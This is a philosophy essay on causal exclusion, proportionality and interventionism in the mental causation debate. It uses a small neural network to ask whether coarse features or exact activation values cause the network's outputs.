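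Zhang (2021), in *Trope Mental Causation*, accepts that tropes may have no properties but argues that this doesn't solve the problem. A trope still belongs to types, and its causal powers might come from them. Whether they do depends on how singular causation is related to laws. On a *generalist* view, one thing causes another because a law connects things of those types, so we can still ask which type, and therefore which law, was responsible for the effect. On a *singularist* view, particular causes come first and laws only summarise them. A trope's effects then don't depend on its types, and Robb's answer stands. But Zhang argues that the mental type then has no causal role at all, and most people in the debate had hoped to show that it has one.

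The choice affects what an engineer could learn from the network. If the singularist is right, this particular activation caused this output, and the type "unequal" contributed nothing to it. To find out whether (0, 1) would have produced the same output, the engineer still has to consider types, because she is asking what other activations would have done. If the generalist is right, there are two laws, one about the values (1, 0) and one about unequal values, and both hold without exception in suitable conditions. Nothing so far gives priority to the law about exact values. Zhang's statement of the problem needs an extra premise to reach the conclusion that only the physical type matters. This premise, a form of the exclusion principle, is that if a trope's belonging to one type is enough to give it a power, its belonging to any other type is irrelevant.

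## The exclusion argument, premise by premise

Zhang's version of the problem needed an exclusion principle before it could conclude that only the physical type matters. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets such a principle beside three claims that many philosophers of mind want to keep. The four cannot all be true:

- *Non-reductionism*: mental properties are distinct from physical properties, although physical properties necessitate them.
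- *Completeness*: for every event, there is a complete causal explanation that cites only physical properties.
- *Mental causation*: mental properties causally explain some events.
- *Exclusion*: when one set of properties gives a complete causal explanation of an event, no other properties causally explain it.

Suppose a pain explains a wince. By completeness, physical properties fully explain the wince. By non-reductionism, being a pain is not one of those properties. Exclusion then implies that the pain doesn't explain the wince after all. Dropping any one of the four claims removes the contradiction, and each has opponents.

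### Kim's two stages

Jaegwon Kim turned this conflict into an argument, which he revised several times between 1989 and 2005. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct the last version step by step in *The “Supervenience Argument”*. Suppose that a thought about the noise outside causes a decision to close the window. If mental properties supervene on physical ones, the thought and the decision each have a physical base, meaning a physical property of the brain that guarantees the mental one.

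Stage one starts from the decision, which was bound to occur given its base, whatever had happened earlier. Kim called the underlying idea Edwards' dictum, after Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who held that God creates the world anew at each moment, so that its past states produce nothing. The decision seems to have two sources, the earlier thought and the decision's present base. Kim reconciles them by concluding that the thought can cause the decision only by causing that base.

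Stage two concerns what causes the decision's base. The thought also has a base, which guarantees the thought and so is at least as good a candidate for causing whatever the thought causes. The decision's base would then have two sufficient causes. Kim allows this only in cases of genuine overdetermination, such as two marksmen whose bullets reach the victim's heart at the same instant. Unlike the marksmen, the thought and its base are not independent of each other. So only one of them can be the cause, and since a physical event needs a physical cause, it must be the thought's base. Mendola (2022) states the consequence in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*: if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties.

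Stage one is the weaker half. Kistler, in *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, objects that the decision's two sources don't compete. There is an equilateral triangle on a sheet of paper because someone drew it, and also because the triangle has three equal angles. The drawing caused the triangle, whereas the equal angles guarantee the equal sides without causing anything. A decision can likewise have both a mental cause and a physical base. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, also sees no tension between the two. But stage two doesn't depend on stage one, because it can start from any case in which something mental seems to cause something physical, such as a decision that moves an arm.

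Marras and Yli-Vakkuri mainly criticize Kim's unstated assumption that instances of different properties are different events. Kim needs this assumption because non-reductionists hold that mental and physical *properties* differ, while his exclusion principle is about *causes*, which are events. The assumption comes from his own account of events, and someone who takes a single event to be an instance of both properties will count only one cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim begs the question. Their criticism is fair to his wording, but it is weaker against the worry behind it, because one can still ask which property of the single event mattered, as Davidson's critics did.

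### What supports each premise

The main argument for the non-reductionism premise is that properties such as pain are multiply realised. Identity theorists reject non-reductionism, and their reply comes last in the discussion below because it changes the question most.

The usual support for completeness is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the no-gap argument. Physicists have explained many physical events without needing a distinctively mental cause, and although their account still has gaps, it seems very unlikely that mental causes will fill them. This argument is empirical, and some philosophers read the evidence differently. Robin Hendry finds signs in chemistry that wholes influence their parts in ways that physics alone doesn't cover. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that if completeness conflicts with our established practice of explaining things by beliefs and decisions,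 we should give up completeness. Kistler points to chaotic systems, whose distant future no one can predict from measurements of finite precision, and suggests that psychological laws might help determine what happens in them. But his conclusion depends on treating a limit on what anyone could know about a brain's state as a limit on what that state determines.

Completeness doesn't by itself rule out mental causes. In Kim's version, a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time, but it may have other causes too. Kim avoided the stronger claim that *only* physical events cause physical events because he thought it would assume what he wanted to prove. The argument therefore depends mostly on the exclusion premise.

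Everyday life gives us reason to believe in mental causation. If no decision ever moved an arm in virtue of being a decision, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for anything, and arguably nobody would act at all. The psychologist Daniel Wegner nevertheless argued that conscious intentions are by-products of the unconscious processes that actually cause our actions, citing Benjamin Libet's experiments among other evidence.

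Supporters of exclusion usually appeal to coincidence. If every action had one complete cause in the brain and another in the mind, two processes would have to produce the same movement every time anyone acted. But the principle can't rule out every second cause, because, as Alvin Goldman saw in 1969, that would rule out causal chains. In the small network, the first hidden layer is sufficient for the output and so is the second, yet neither excludes the other, since the first acts through the second. Weslake therefore exempts causes that lie on the same chain.

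The wording of the exclusion principle determines whether a close tie between mind and brain protects the mental cause or rules it out. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's 1989 version, which says that two complete and independent explanations of the same event cannot coexist. Kim declined to define "complete" and "independent", hoping that examples would make them clear enough. By 2005 his principle said that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination. A property and its base are not independent, so the earlier version lets both explain the same event. The later version doesn't let both be sufficient causes of it, because causes that depend on each other don't count as genuine overdetermination.

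### The argument applied to the network

On the run with input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first hidden layer takes the values (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second takes (1, 0, 1, 0). In coarser terms, the first layer registers a difference in the first pair only, and the second registers a mismatch between the pairs, meaning that k₁ and k₂ are unequal. It is natural to say that the second layer registered a mismatch because the first registered a difference in just one pair.

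In stage one, Kim would argue that the second layer registers a mismatch because it holds the values (1, 0, 1, 0). If an experimenter patched those four numbers into a run with input (0, 0, 0, 0), the second layer would register a mismatch even though the first layer had registered no difference. So the first layer's coarse property, "encodes a difference", can bring about the mismatch only by bringing about (1, 0, 1, 0). In stage two, Kim would point out that the first layer's values (1, 0, 0, 0) and the weights already give (1, 0, 1, 0), by four short sums. Kim would then ask what "encodes a difference" contributes beyond those values and weights.

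As in the original argument, the coarse property has more than one realiser, and the exact value that realises it on this run both guarantees it and suffices for what follows. Weslake points out that in the philosophy of mind it is a substantial assumption that one state does both. Most non-reductive physicalists think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so the brain state that moves the arm doesn't guarantee the thought by itself. In the network, (1, 0) guarantees that the two units are unequal, but not that their inequality stands for a difference in the input. The exclusion argument applies most directly to the inequality, and "encodes" here refers only to that inequality.

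Completeness is a hypothesis about nature in the case of brains, but it holds by construction for the network, because the equations define every number after the inputs solely as a function of earlier numbers. This guarantee covers only the computation, not a machine that carries it out. If a stray particle flips a bit in the machine's memory during the run, the result may not be 0.01, and the equations don't explain why. The claim that these activation values suffice for a physical output is therefore an empirical claim about working hardware.

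The coarse description of the network is also complete for coarse effects. With inputs of 0 and 1, knowing which pairs differ is enough to determine whether the second layer registers a mismatch, and a mismatch is enough for a positive output. Everyday psychology is not complete in this way, since a cramp can prevent a decision from leading to a movement. For the network, one could therefore reverse the exclusion argument and say that the exact values don't explain the positive output because the coarse explanation is complete. For brains, Kim favours the physical explanation because he holds that physical events have physical causes. The corresponding rule for the network favours exact values only when the effect is also exact. For example, with input (3, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0.03 instead of 0.01, and the coarse description can't distinguish these results.

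There is also less at stake with networks than with minds. Someone who concludes that the property "encodes a difference" causes nothing loses a convenient way of talking about a network, but she doesn't have to doubt that she herself acts.

### Activation values have realisers too

An activation value has realisers of its own. When a unit has the value 1, its having that value consists in some pattern of electric charges in memory, and machines with different number formats or chips store the value in different patterns. This is a problem for an engineer who might accept the argument and conclude that activations are the real causes and features are only summaries of them.

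In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, Ellis and Drossel (2019) describe how far this flexibility goes. Software has several levels of language, from the application program down to the machine code of a particular chip, and hardware has levels from whole computers through logic gates and transistors to ions and moving charges. A Java virtual machine lets the same program run on processors with different instruction sets, and even a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, has several equivalent designs.

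We can repeat stage two one level down. The value (1, 0) is not the same property as the charge pattern, because other patterns would also realise it. The charge pattern and the circuitry suffice for the charges that make up the output. So if exclusion removes "encodes a difference" as a cause, it removes the activation value in the same way, and it gives no reason to prefer activations to features. Weslake concludes more generally that if exclusion threatens mental properties, it threatens every property except those in the most nearly complete description of the world.

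Ellis and Drossel reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They hold that the program controls the electrons, because loading a different program would send different currents through the transistors. They also regard multiple realisation as a key sign of this downward control, since any hardware state that performs the required function will do. In their view, physics is causally complete only in a context that includes the program, the data and the people using the machine. Their counterfactual is true, but a defender of completeness can accept it, because a loaded program is a physical state of the memory and so is already part of a full physical description of the machine.

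Kim had an answer to the charge that exclusion spreads to everything. He distinguished between *levels*, which run from wholes down to their parts, and *orders*, which concern the properties of a single thing. A second-order property is the property of having some other property that does a certain job. Block's example is dormitivity, the property of having some property that causes sleep. A sleeping pill has dormitivity because of its chemical make-up, and both properties belong to the same pill. Kim held that exclusion works between orders but doesn't pass from wholes to their parts, because wholes can have powers that none of their parts has. Haemoglobin, which Kistler discusses, has such a power. Its four folded chains of amino acids form a structure that binds oxygen in the lungs, and no single amino acid in it has any tendency to do so.

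This answer doesn't protect activation values from exclusion. For a block of memory, holding the number 1 means having some charge pattern that functions as a 1 in the rest of the machine. That is a second-order property of the same block that has the charge pattern, so on Kim's own account the charge pattern excludes it as a cause. His distinction might keep the exclusion from continuing down to single electrons, since the total charge in a memory cell doesn't belong to any one electron. But then the cause is the state of the chip, not the feature or the activation.

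Block doubts that the descent stops anywhere. He states the exclusion argument in terms of supervenience, without mentioning orders. If the properties at every level supervene on properties at a lower one, causal power seems to drain down from each level to the next, and if there is no lowest level, none remains anywhere. He argues that physicists don't yet know whether there is a lowest level. By his count, the Standard Model has eighteen elementary particles, but many physicists were expecting a deeper theory to replace it. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, until physicists settle the question, nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death. This argument is absurd, and Block blames the exclusion principle for leading to it.

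Block concedes that someone could dispute the step from "each level loses its causal power to the one below" to "there is no causation", which involves an infinite series. Neil Campbell, who examines the role of Edwards' dictum in stage one, thinks the argument may not generalise at all, but adds that non-reductive physicalists can't use his reasoning. The comparison of activations with features doesn't depend on settling this, because a single step down, from numbers to charges, already removes any advantage the activations had.

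### Replies that keep both causes

One way to avoid competition between causes is to give each its own effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a belief leads someone to hail a cab. A physical property of the belief explains exactly how the arm moves, while the belief's content explains why the movement counts as hailing a cab. Similarly, the activations (1, 0) would explain why the output is 0.01, and their inequality would explain why it is positive. But whatever produces an output of 0.01 thereby produces a positive output, so the output's being positive still has two causes.

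#### Harmless overdetermination

In 2003 Karen Bennett defended the view that an effect can have both a mental and a physical cause without being objectionably overdetermined. The marksmen overdetermine a death because either bullet could have arrived without the other and would still have killed. In the network, the values (1, 0) can't occur without the inequality, as the screening-off test showed, so it is no coincidence that both properties lead to the output.

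Bennett wanted a solution that dualists could not also use. Dualists believe that the brain event could have occurred without the mental one, just as one bullet could have arrived without the other, so they still have to explain the coincidence.

Kim had argued that if mind and brain were both sufficient causes, then in a world without the physical cause, the mental cause would produce a physical effect on its own, and completeness would fail. Block replies that if we removed one physical realiser, the likeliest replacement would be another physical realiser, so the mental cause would not act alone. Suppose Cain strangled Abel. If both men had eaten slightly different food for ten years, they would have consisted largely of different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel. Likewise, in the network, the replacement for (1, 0) is (0, 1), another activation value.

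The main objection is that dependence explains why the second cause is no coincidence, but not why it is a cause. A shadow also depends on the object that casts it, but that doesn't make the shadow a cause of what the object does. In *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, Kroedel argues that if an effect would not have occurred without an earlier event, that event is one of its causes, and that mental events can meet this condition. He admits that the condition also counts some odd things as causes. When someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line, the ladder conducts electricity and the person gets a shock. What realises the ladder's opacity overlaps with what realises its conductivity, so by this condition the opacity caused the shock as well. Kroedel thinks that attempts to tighten the condition run into problems, and he uses a separate test of explanatory relevance to deal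 with opacity. So on his view, even if "encodes a difference" counts as a cause, it may not be a good explanation.

#### Inclusion of powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson tie the two causes together more closely. On their view, a realised property has some of the causal powers of its realiser and no others. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but we don't treat them as competing causes, because the foot is part of Gus. Similarly, if the powers of pain are among the powers of its physical realiser, the pain's causal contribution is part of the realiser's.

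In the network, the values (3, 0) have the power to produce an output of 0.03 when the second pair is the same, and the values (1, 0) have the power to produce 0.01. Inequality has only the power they share, which is to produce a positive output. If an engineer wired a lamp to the first unit alone, (1, 0) would light it and (0, 1) would not, so the exact values (1, 0) have a power that inequality lacks.

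This picture fits the network well, and it even reverses the usual impression of which property is idle. The coarse property corresponds to the foot that touched the toe, while the power to light a lamp contributed nothing to the output. But "has some of the same powers" can mean two things. If it means that both properties share one power, a critic will ask which property gives the activation that power, and will answer that the exact value does. If it means that each property has its own power of the same kind, two powers produce one output, which is overdetermined again. Shoemaker and Wilson need the first reading, along with some reason not to give the exact value priority.

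#### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give up part of the claim. They distinguish *efficacy* from *relevance*. An efficacious property produces the effect, while a property can be relevant just by ensuring that some efficacious property is present. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, the impact of certain molecules breaks the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecules would strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. The temperature is a good explanation even if it did not itself produce the crack. It also provides information that a list of impacts would omit, namely that other molecules would have broken the glass if these had not.

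Likewise, the inequality of the two units ensures that one or the other has a positive value to pass on. Most of what researchers say about features would still hold if features were relevant in this way without being efficacious. Critics object that relevance without efficacy is just epiphenomenalism. But an engineer who says only activations are efficacious faces the hardware problem again, because the number 1 doesn't move electrons either. It ensures that the memory holds one of the charge patterns that do. So on Jackson and Pettit's account, the activation value also programs for the output, and it differs from the feature only in degree.

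#### Local identity

Kim responded by denying non-reductionism separately for each kind of creature. He suggested that there may be no general property of pain, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on, each identical with a physical property. David Lewis and others took a similar line. If a mental property is identical with a physical one, there aren't two properties to compete as causes, so exclusion doesn't arise. Identity would also stop drainage, if properties at each level were identical with properties at the level below. But then a human and an octopus in pain wouldn't share a single property of being in pain, only a resemblance between their states and the word we use for both.

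Splitting the property into kinds is harder to justify for the network. Human and octopus brains have different structures, so it makes some sense to assign them different kinds of pain. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur in the same two units, with the same weights, on consecutive runs. We would have to say that the network has two properties of encoding a difference, one for each order of the items, although nothing after the first hidden layer responds to which of the two is present. We would then have to replace the rule that the output is positive when exactly one pair differs with a list of cases.

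The engineer could instead identify the feature with a score of 1 along the direction (1, 1), which both realisers have when the inputs are 0 and 1. This explains why the two realisers have the same effect. But a score of 1 is still a coarse property, since the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two different ways of having it. Someone who believes in exclusion will therefore say that the exact values already cause the effect, leaving nothing for the score to cause.

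## Which property makes the difference?

In the exclusion argument, the only test of a property is whether it is enough for an effect. If a coarse property is enough, so is any exact value that realises it, and the argument then leads to the conclusion that the exact value is the cause. In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed a further standard, *proportionality*, which requires a cause to be exactly as specific as its effect requires.

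### Red or scarlet

Sophie, the pigeon in Yablo's example, has learned to peck at red targets and ignore all others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but calling it the cause wrongly suggests that she might have ignored a crimson target. Yablo preferred to say that she pecked because the target was red. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he also claimed that citing the scarlet color as the cause in this case is false, not just misleading. But he didn't require every cause to be proportional. He wrote that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates, as Rubenstein notes in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* (2024).

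Yablo's later definition relies on screening off. A cause is *enough* for an effect if the effect would still have followed had the cause occurred in some other specific way. It is *required* if the effect would not have followed from a more general version of the cause alone. A proportional cause is both. Being red is enough, because Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red, and it is required, because she would have ignored a target that was coloured but not red. Being scarlet is enough but not required, because another shade of red would also have made her peck.

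Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*, a more specific way of being red. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* points out that the terms are relative, since red is itself a determinate of coloured. Menzies sets out Yablo's answer to Kim in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*. Yablo argues that a determinate doesn't stop its determinable from having effects, and that mental properties are related to neural ones as determinables are to determinates, or in a closely analogous way.

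Many philosophers reject the comparison between minds and colours. A scarlet thing has to be red, whatever the laws of nature. But physicalists often say that brain states guarantee mental states only in worlds physically like ours, because they don't want to call dualism logically impossible. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, avoid relying on the comparison for this reason. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the mental–physical relation also fails two other requirements. Determinates of one determinable must be incompatible, as scarlet and crimson are, and no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. *Determination and mental causation* reached a similar conclusion in 1997 about two common accounts of the mind, the token identity theory and the view that mental states are dispositions.

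The small network only partly fits the colour model. Units with the values (1, 0) must be unequal, just as anything scarlet must be red, and they can't have the values (0, 1) at the same time. But (1, 0) is both a way for the units to be unequal and a way for the second unit to be at 0, and neither of those properties is a more specific form of the other.

### Two counterfactuals

List and Menzies keep the idea of proportionality and replace Yablo's definition. On their account, a property F makes a difference to a property G when two counterfactuals are true:

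- *Presence*: if F were present, G would be present.
- *Absence*: if F were absent, G would be absent.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and cures an illness at 150 mg or above. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because he might have taken 200 mg instead and still recovered.

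We evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the situations most similar to the actual one in which its if-clause is true. On David Lewis's standard theory, the actual situation is more similar to itself than any other situation is, so the presence condition is automatically true whenever F and G both occurred. "More than 50 mg" would then count as a difference-maker for the patient who took 150 mg. List and Menzies avoid this by letting several situations count as equally similar, so that patients on other doses can be relevant too.

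List and Menzies then prove when a mental property and its realiser can both make a difference to some behaviour. Suppose the mental property makes a difference. If the behaviour also occurs in some of the closest situations where that property has a different realiser, the actual realiser fails the absence condition, so only the mental property is a cause. They call this *downwards exclusion*, and it reverses Kim's conclusion. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* classes it as a more radical reply than Bennett's, which counts both as causes.

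If the behaviour does depend on the realiser, and situations with other realisers are among the closest, the mental property fails the presence condition and the realiser excludes it. For example, a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson pecks because the target is crimson, not because it is red. When situations with other realisers are further away, both properties can pass, and neither excludes the other. So whether exclusion holds, and in which direction, varies from system to system.

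List and Menzies apply this to an experiment from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech. The researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, which encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of spikes can give the same rate, so one intention can have many neural realisers. List and Menzies argue that another sequence realising the same intention would have led to the same reach, so the intention, not the particular sequence, caused the reach. The recordings make this plausible but don't establish it. Firing rates could predict the reach reasonably well even if the timing of the spikes also mattered, and the program was wrong about a third of the time.

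### Which alternative is nearest?

We can carry out the swap in the network while keeping the second pair of inputs fixed. With input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two hidden units have the values (1, 0). If we replace these values with (0, 1), the output is still 0.01. If we replace them with (0, 0), every later unit falls to 0, and the network's answer changes from "the relations differ" to "the relations are alike".

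The inequality of the two units therefore meets both conditions for making a difference to the answer. Their exact values, (1, 0), meet the presence condition, but whether they meet the absence condition depends on what the output would have been if the units had not had those values. We can't work that out from the weights until we say which values the units would have had instead.

If we consider only values that inputs of 0 and 1 can produce, changing (1, 0) to (0, 0) alters one unit, while changing it to (0, 1) alters two. As points on a plane, (0, 0) is 1 away from (1, 0), and (0, 1) is about 1.41 away. Counting changes to the inputs gives the same ranking, because changing either of the original inputs makes the two equal. By all these measures, (0, 0) is the nearest alternative, and changing to it flips the answer, so the exact value makes a difference after all.

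If the inputs can be decimals, the ranking changes. A first pair of (0.9, 0) still gives unequal hidden values, (0.9, 0), and a positive output, 0.009. No alternative is the nearest, because 0.99 is closer to 1 than 0.9 is, and 0.999 is closer still. So in the table, all first pairs within 0.1 of the original count as equally close.

| How we choose the closest alternatives | Closest alternatives to (1, 0) | Output | Does inequality make the difference? | Does the exact value? |
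|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest units changed, inputs of 0 and 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
| Other realisers of the same property, inputs of 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | 0.01 | yes | no |
| Inputs within 0.1, decimals allowed | for example (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0) | 0.009 and 0.011 | yes | no |

List and Menzies accept that the choice depends on context. Economists sometimes require a causal relation to hold when people's knowledge changes, and geneticists usually require it to hold when the environment changes. List and Menzies suggest that scientists who study higher-level properties typically require causal relations to hold when the physical realisation changes. If so, other realisers count as close, and downwards exclusion will be common.

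This convention determines which activations we compare, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it doesn't decide the result in advance. The output stays at 0.01 because both units feed into the next layer with the same weights. With different weights, it could have changed.

We also have a reason to compare realisers even when they aren't the nearest alternatives. Suppose a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses, and that if the bolt had not snapped suddenly, it would not have snapped at all. If a gradual snap would also have brought the bridge down, the suddenness still seems unnecessary detail. Rubenstein uses a case like this to show that the alternatives relevant to proportionality need not be the ones that ordinary counterfactuals pick out. Yablo's test handles the bolt well because its result depends on what would have happened if the bolt had snapped in some other way. For the network, the result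 depends on what would have happened if the units had been unequal but had values other than (1, 0). The alternative (0, 0) is therefore irrelevant, and the exact value fails the test however we measure distance.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we state the contrast. The output was positive because the units had the values (1, 0) rather than (0, 0), but it would have been the same if they had had the values (0, 1). Rubenstein reports Maslen's proposal that a causal claim is true if some relevant contrast makes it true. On this proposal, an overly specific claim can be true but misleading, because it suggests the wrong contrast.

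### Changing the effect

The exact value can also meet both conditions whichever alternative is nearest. On the run with input (0, 1, 0, 0), the second hidden unit takes the value 1. The cause must be in the inputs, because the hidden units' joint value already includes the second unit's value. Of the four possible first pairs, only (0, 1) makes the second hidden unit positive, so the exact pair meets both conditions. "The pair differs" fails the presence condition if (1, 0) counts as close, because (1, 0) also differs but leaves the second hidden unit at 0.

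On that same run, the pair's having unequal values does make the difference to the network's answer, since (1, 0) would have given the same answer. So the right amount of detail depends on the effect. If decimals are allowed and the effect is an output of exactly 0.01, the difference-maker in the hidden layer is the property of having values that sum to 1. This is less specific than having the values (1, 0) but more specific than having unequal values, since (3, 0) gives 0.03.

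#### Separate effects for property and realiser

Some non-reductionists conclude that a property and its realiser don't compete because they have different effects. An earlier version of this reply faced the objection that whatever produces an output of 0.01 thereby produces a positive output. *Causal Exclusion and Causal Autonomism* (Cai 2018) sets out Lei Zhong's argument against the assumption behind this objection. Zhong argues that if causes are difference-makers, a cause of an exact effect need not cause that effect's coarser properties, and a cause of a coarse effect need not cause its exact realiser. On this view, the monkey's intention would cause the action of reaching for the fruit, and the specific neural pattern would cause the exact movement of the arm.

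The reply fits the network less well. With inputs of 0 and 1, both realisers of inequality produce the same numbers in every later unit, so inequality makes the difference to those exact numbers as well as to whether the output is positive. The values (1, 0) have no separate effect unless something responds to the two units individually, as the lamp wired to the first unit did. Zhong's argument works only if differences between the realisers of a cause produce differences between the realisers of its effect, and this network's weights remove those differences.

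Cai objects that assigning the two properties separate effects doesn't solve the problem for their particular occurrences. Without the particular occurrence of inequality on our run, the output would not have been positive, and so would not have been 0.01. That occurrence therefore caused the exact output, and it competes with the particular occurrence of (1, 0) for that effect. Davidson and Robb avoid this problem because they hold that there is only one particular here, but non-reductionists who distinguish the two particulars still face it.

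Cai drops the presence condition, saying that it is trivially true of things that have already happened. Cai attributes this view to List and Menzies, but they explicitly reject it. If we restore the condition, we have to ask whether this very occurrence of inequality could have had a different realiser, such as (3, 0), which would have given 0.03. The same question came up about tropes, and we can't answer it from the numbers.

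### Properties that fit too well

Sophie would also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. So the property of seeing a red target, being offered food, being tickled or having her cerebellum stimulated fits her pecking better than seeing a red target does, yet it seems a worse cause to cite. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* takes this example from Franklin-Hall and lists *Against proportionality*, by Sober and Shapiro, among the works that make this objection. We can construct a similar property for the network: "the two hidden units are unequal, or an engineer has written 0.01 into the output unit". While the second pair stays the same, this property covers an additional way of getting a positive output, so it can fit the answer better than inequality does.

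Yablo replies by balancing proportionality against *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real division in the world. Critics find naturalness mysterious, and it may not give the right answers. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and at yellow targets, and physicists discover that all and only red or yellow things reflect a particular kind of photon, which the pigeon can't detect as such. "Red or yellow" would then be a fairly natural property, but the discovery shouldn't make it a better explanation of the pecking.

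Woodward suggests representing causes by separate variables when they work through different pathways and we can manipulate them independently. On this advice, showing a red target and feeding are separate causes, as are the hidden units being unequal and an engineer writing a number into the output. But the advice needs a rule for counting pathways. The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) also affect the output through different units, so a strict enough rule would separate them too. They belong together because later layers respond to both in the same way.

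Another reply, which Rubenstein develops in *Cohesive proportionality*, is that the property must be cohesive. One way to make this precise is to require that if two points have the property, so does every point on the straight line between them. The units are unequal at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but equal at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), so inequality fails the requirement. Having a sum above zero meets it, because the sum stays at 1 all along the line. If an experimenter sets the units to (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.01, just as it was at both ends. So the property that meets the requirement is also the one the later layers respond to.

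Irrelevant detail can also pass a test of proportionality if it always accompanies the real cause. Rubenstein's example is "the target was red and black holes exist". Black holes exist in every situation we would normally consider, so this conjunction varies with Sophie's pecking exactly as "the target was red" does. Similarly, a coin's value may vary with the sound it makes on the floor, because coins of different values have different sizes and shapes. In the network, inequality likewise always accompanies a sum above zero on runs that inputs produce, so both properties meet List and Menzies's conditions.

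### Best explanation or only cause?

Even if inequality is the proportional cause, it doesn't follow that the exact value caused nothing. List and Menzies draw that conclusion for cases of downwards exclusion because they take causation to be difference-making. For Kim, a cause *produces* its effect, and in that sense the exact value (1, 0) may still be the cause.

List and Menzies answer that nobody has adequately explained production. If production means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. But the pill plays no part in any process that keeps him from becoming pregnant, whereas the 1 in the first hidden unit is one of the numbers that later units multiply and add to get 0.01. Kim's defenders still need to define production, but this case doesn't show that they can't.

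Proportionality also fails to answer exclusion arguments that rely on sufficiency, as Rubenstein points out. Someone can grant that (1, 0) was too specific to be the difference-maker and still claim that its sufficiency excludes inequality as a cause. A non-reductionist must then argue that a proportional difference-maker is causally relevant, whatever else is sufficient for the effect. The swaps in the network support this better than intuitions about pigeons do, because they show which changes to the hidden units alter the answer. But they don't settle whether causal relevance consists in such facts.

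If every cause had to be proportional, many ordinary causal claims would be false. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, though other poisons would also have killed him. Or suppose that Suzy's rock breaks a window, and that Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. Her throw caused the window to break, though it fails the absence condition. List and Menzies set cases with such backups aside. Cai prefers an account of causation without the proportionality requirement to Zhong's, since the main drawback of dropping it is that we would accept more causal claims as true, including the claim that the target's scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck. But Cai also looks for a third account, which would keep the idea that causes vary with their effects and avoid some of the drawbacks of proportionality. In *Disproportional mental causation*, Tiehen (2011) argues that mental states sometimes cause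 effects to which they aren't proportional, and takes this to favour views on which mental states and their realisers don't compete.

In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) treats proportionality as a matter of degree rather than a condition that a causal claim must meet to be true. In his framework, the values (1, 0) are a cause of the network's answer because some change to them, such as setting both units to 0, would alter it. Inequality explains the answer better because an engineer can use it to work out which of the values that inputs can produce in the two units would alter the answer, as long as the second pair stays the same.

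## Can one intervene on a property without changing the activation?

For Woodward, something is a cause if changing it in the right way would change its effect. We can't learn anything about a supposed cause from a change that also influences the effect by another route, so he defines an *intervention* to exclude such changes. His definition creates a problem for coarse properties, because nobody can change a coarse property without changing the activation value that realises it.

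According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Georg Henrik von Wright, and then Peter Menzies and Huw Price, tried to define causation in terms of manipulation, which they assumed wasn't itself a causal notion. Woodward's later definition of an intervention mentions causes, so, as Weslake points out, it doesn't reduce causation to anything else. It specifies which experiment would show a causal claim to be true, if anyone could perform it.

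### Woodward's definitions

Woodward published his definitions in 2003, and Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013), quotes them in full. The definition of a cause comes in two parts, both relative to a chosen set of variables:

- *Direct cause*: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value.
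- *Contributing cause*: X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while every variable off that chain stays fixed.

If the set contains all thirteen variables of the small network, h₁ is a direct cause of k₁. It is a contributing cause of the output but not a direct one, because changing h₁ doesn't affect the output while the second hidden layer stays fixed.

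An intervention on X comes from some further variable, I, such as a command that writes a number into a unit. Woodward calls I an *intervention variable* for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that at some settings X depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y whose path to Y bypasses X.

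Suppose an engineer wants to know whether h₁ affects the output. She changes the input from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), which takes h₁ from 1 to 0, and the output stays at 0.01. But the new input also raises h₂ from 0 to 1, which affects the output by a path that bypasses h₁. Her test therefore breaks condition 3 and doesn't show that h₁ is irrelevant. If she keeps the original input and sets h₁ to 0 directly, the output falls to 0.

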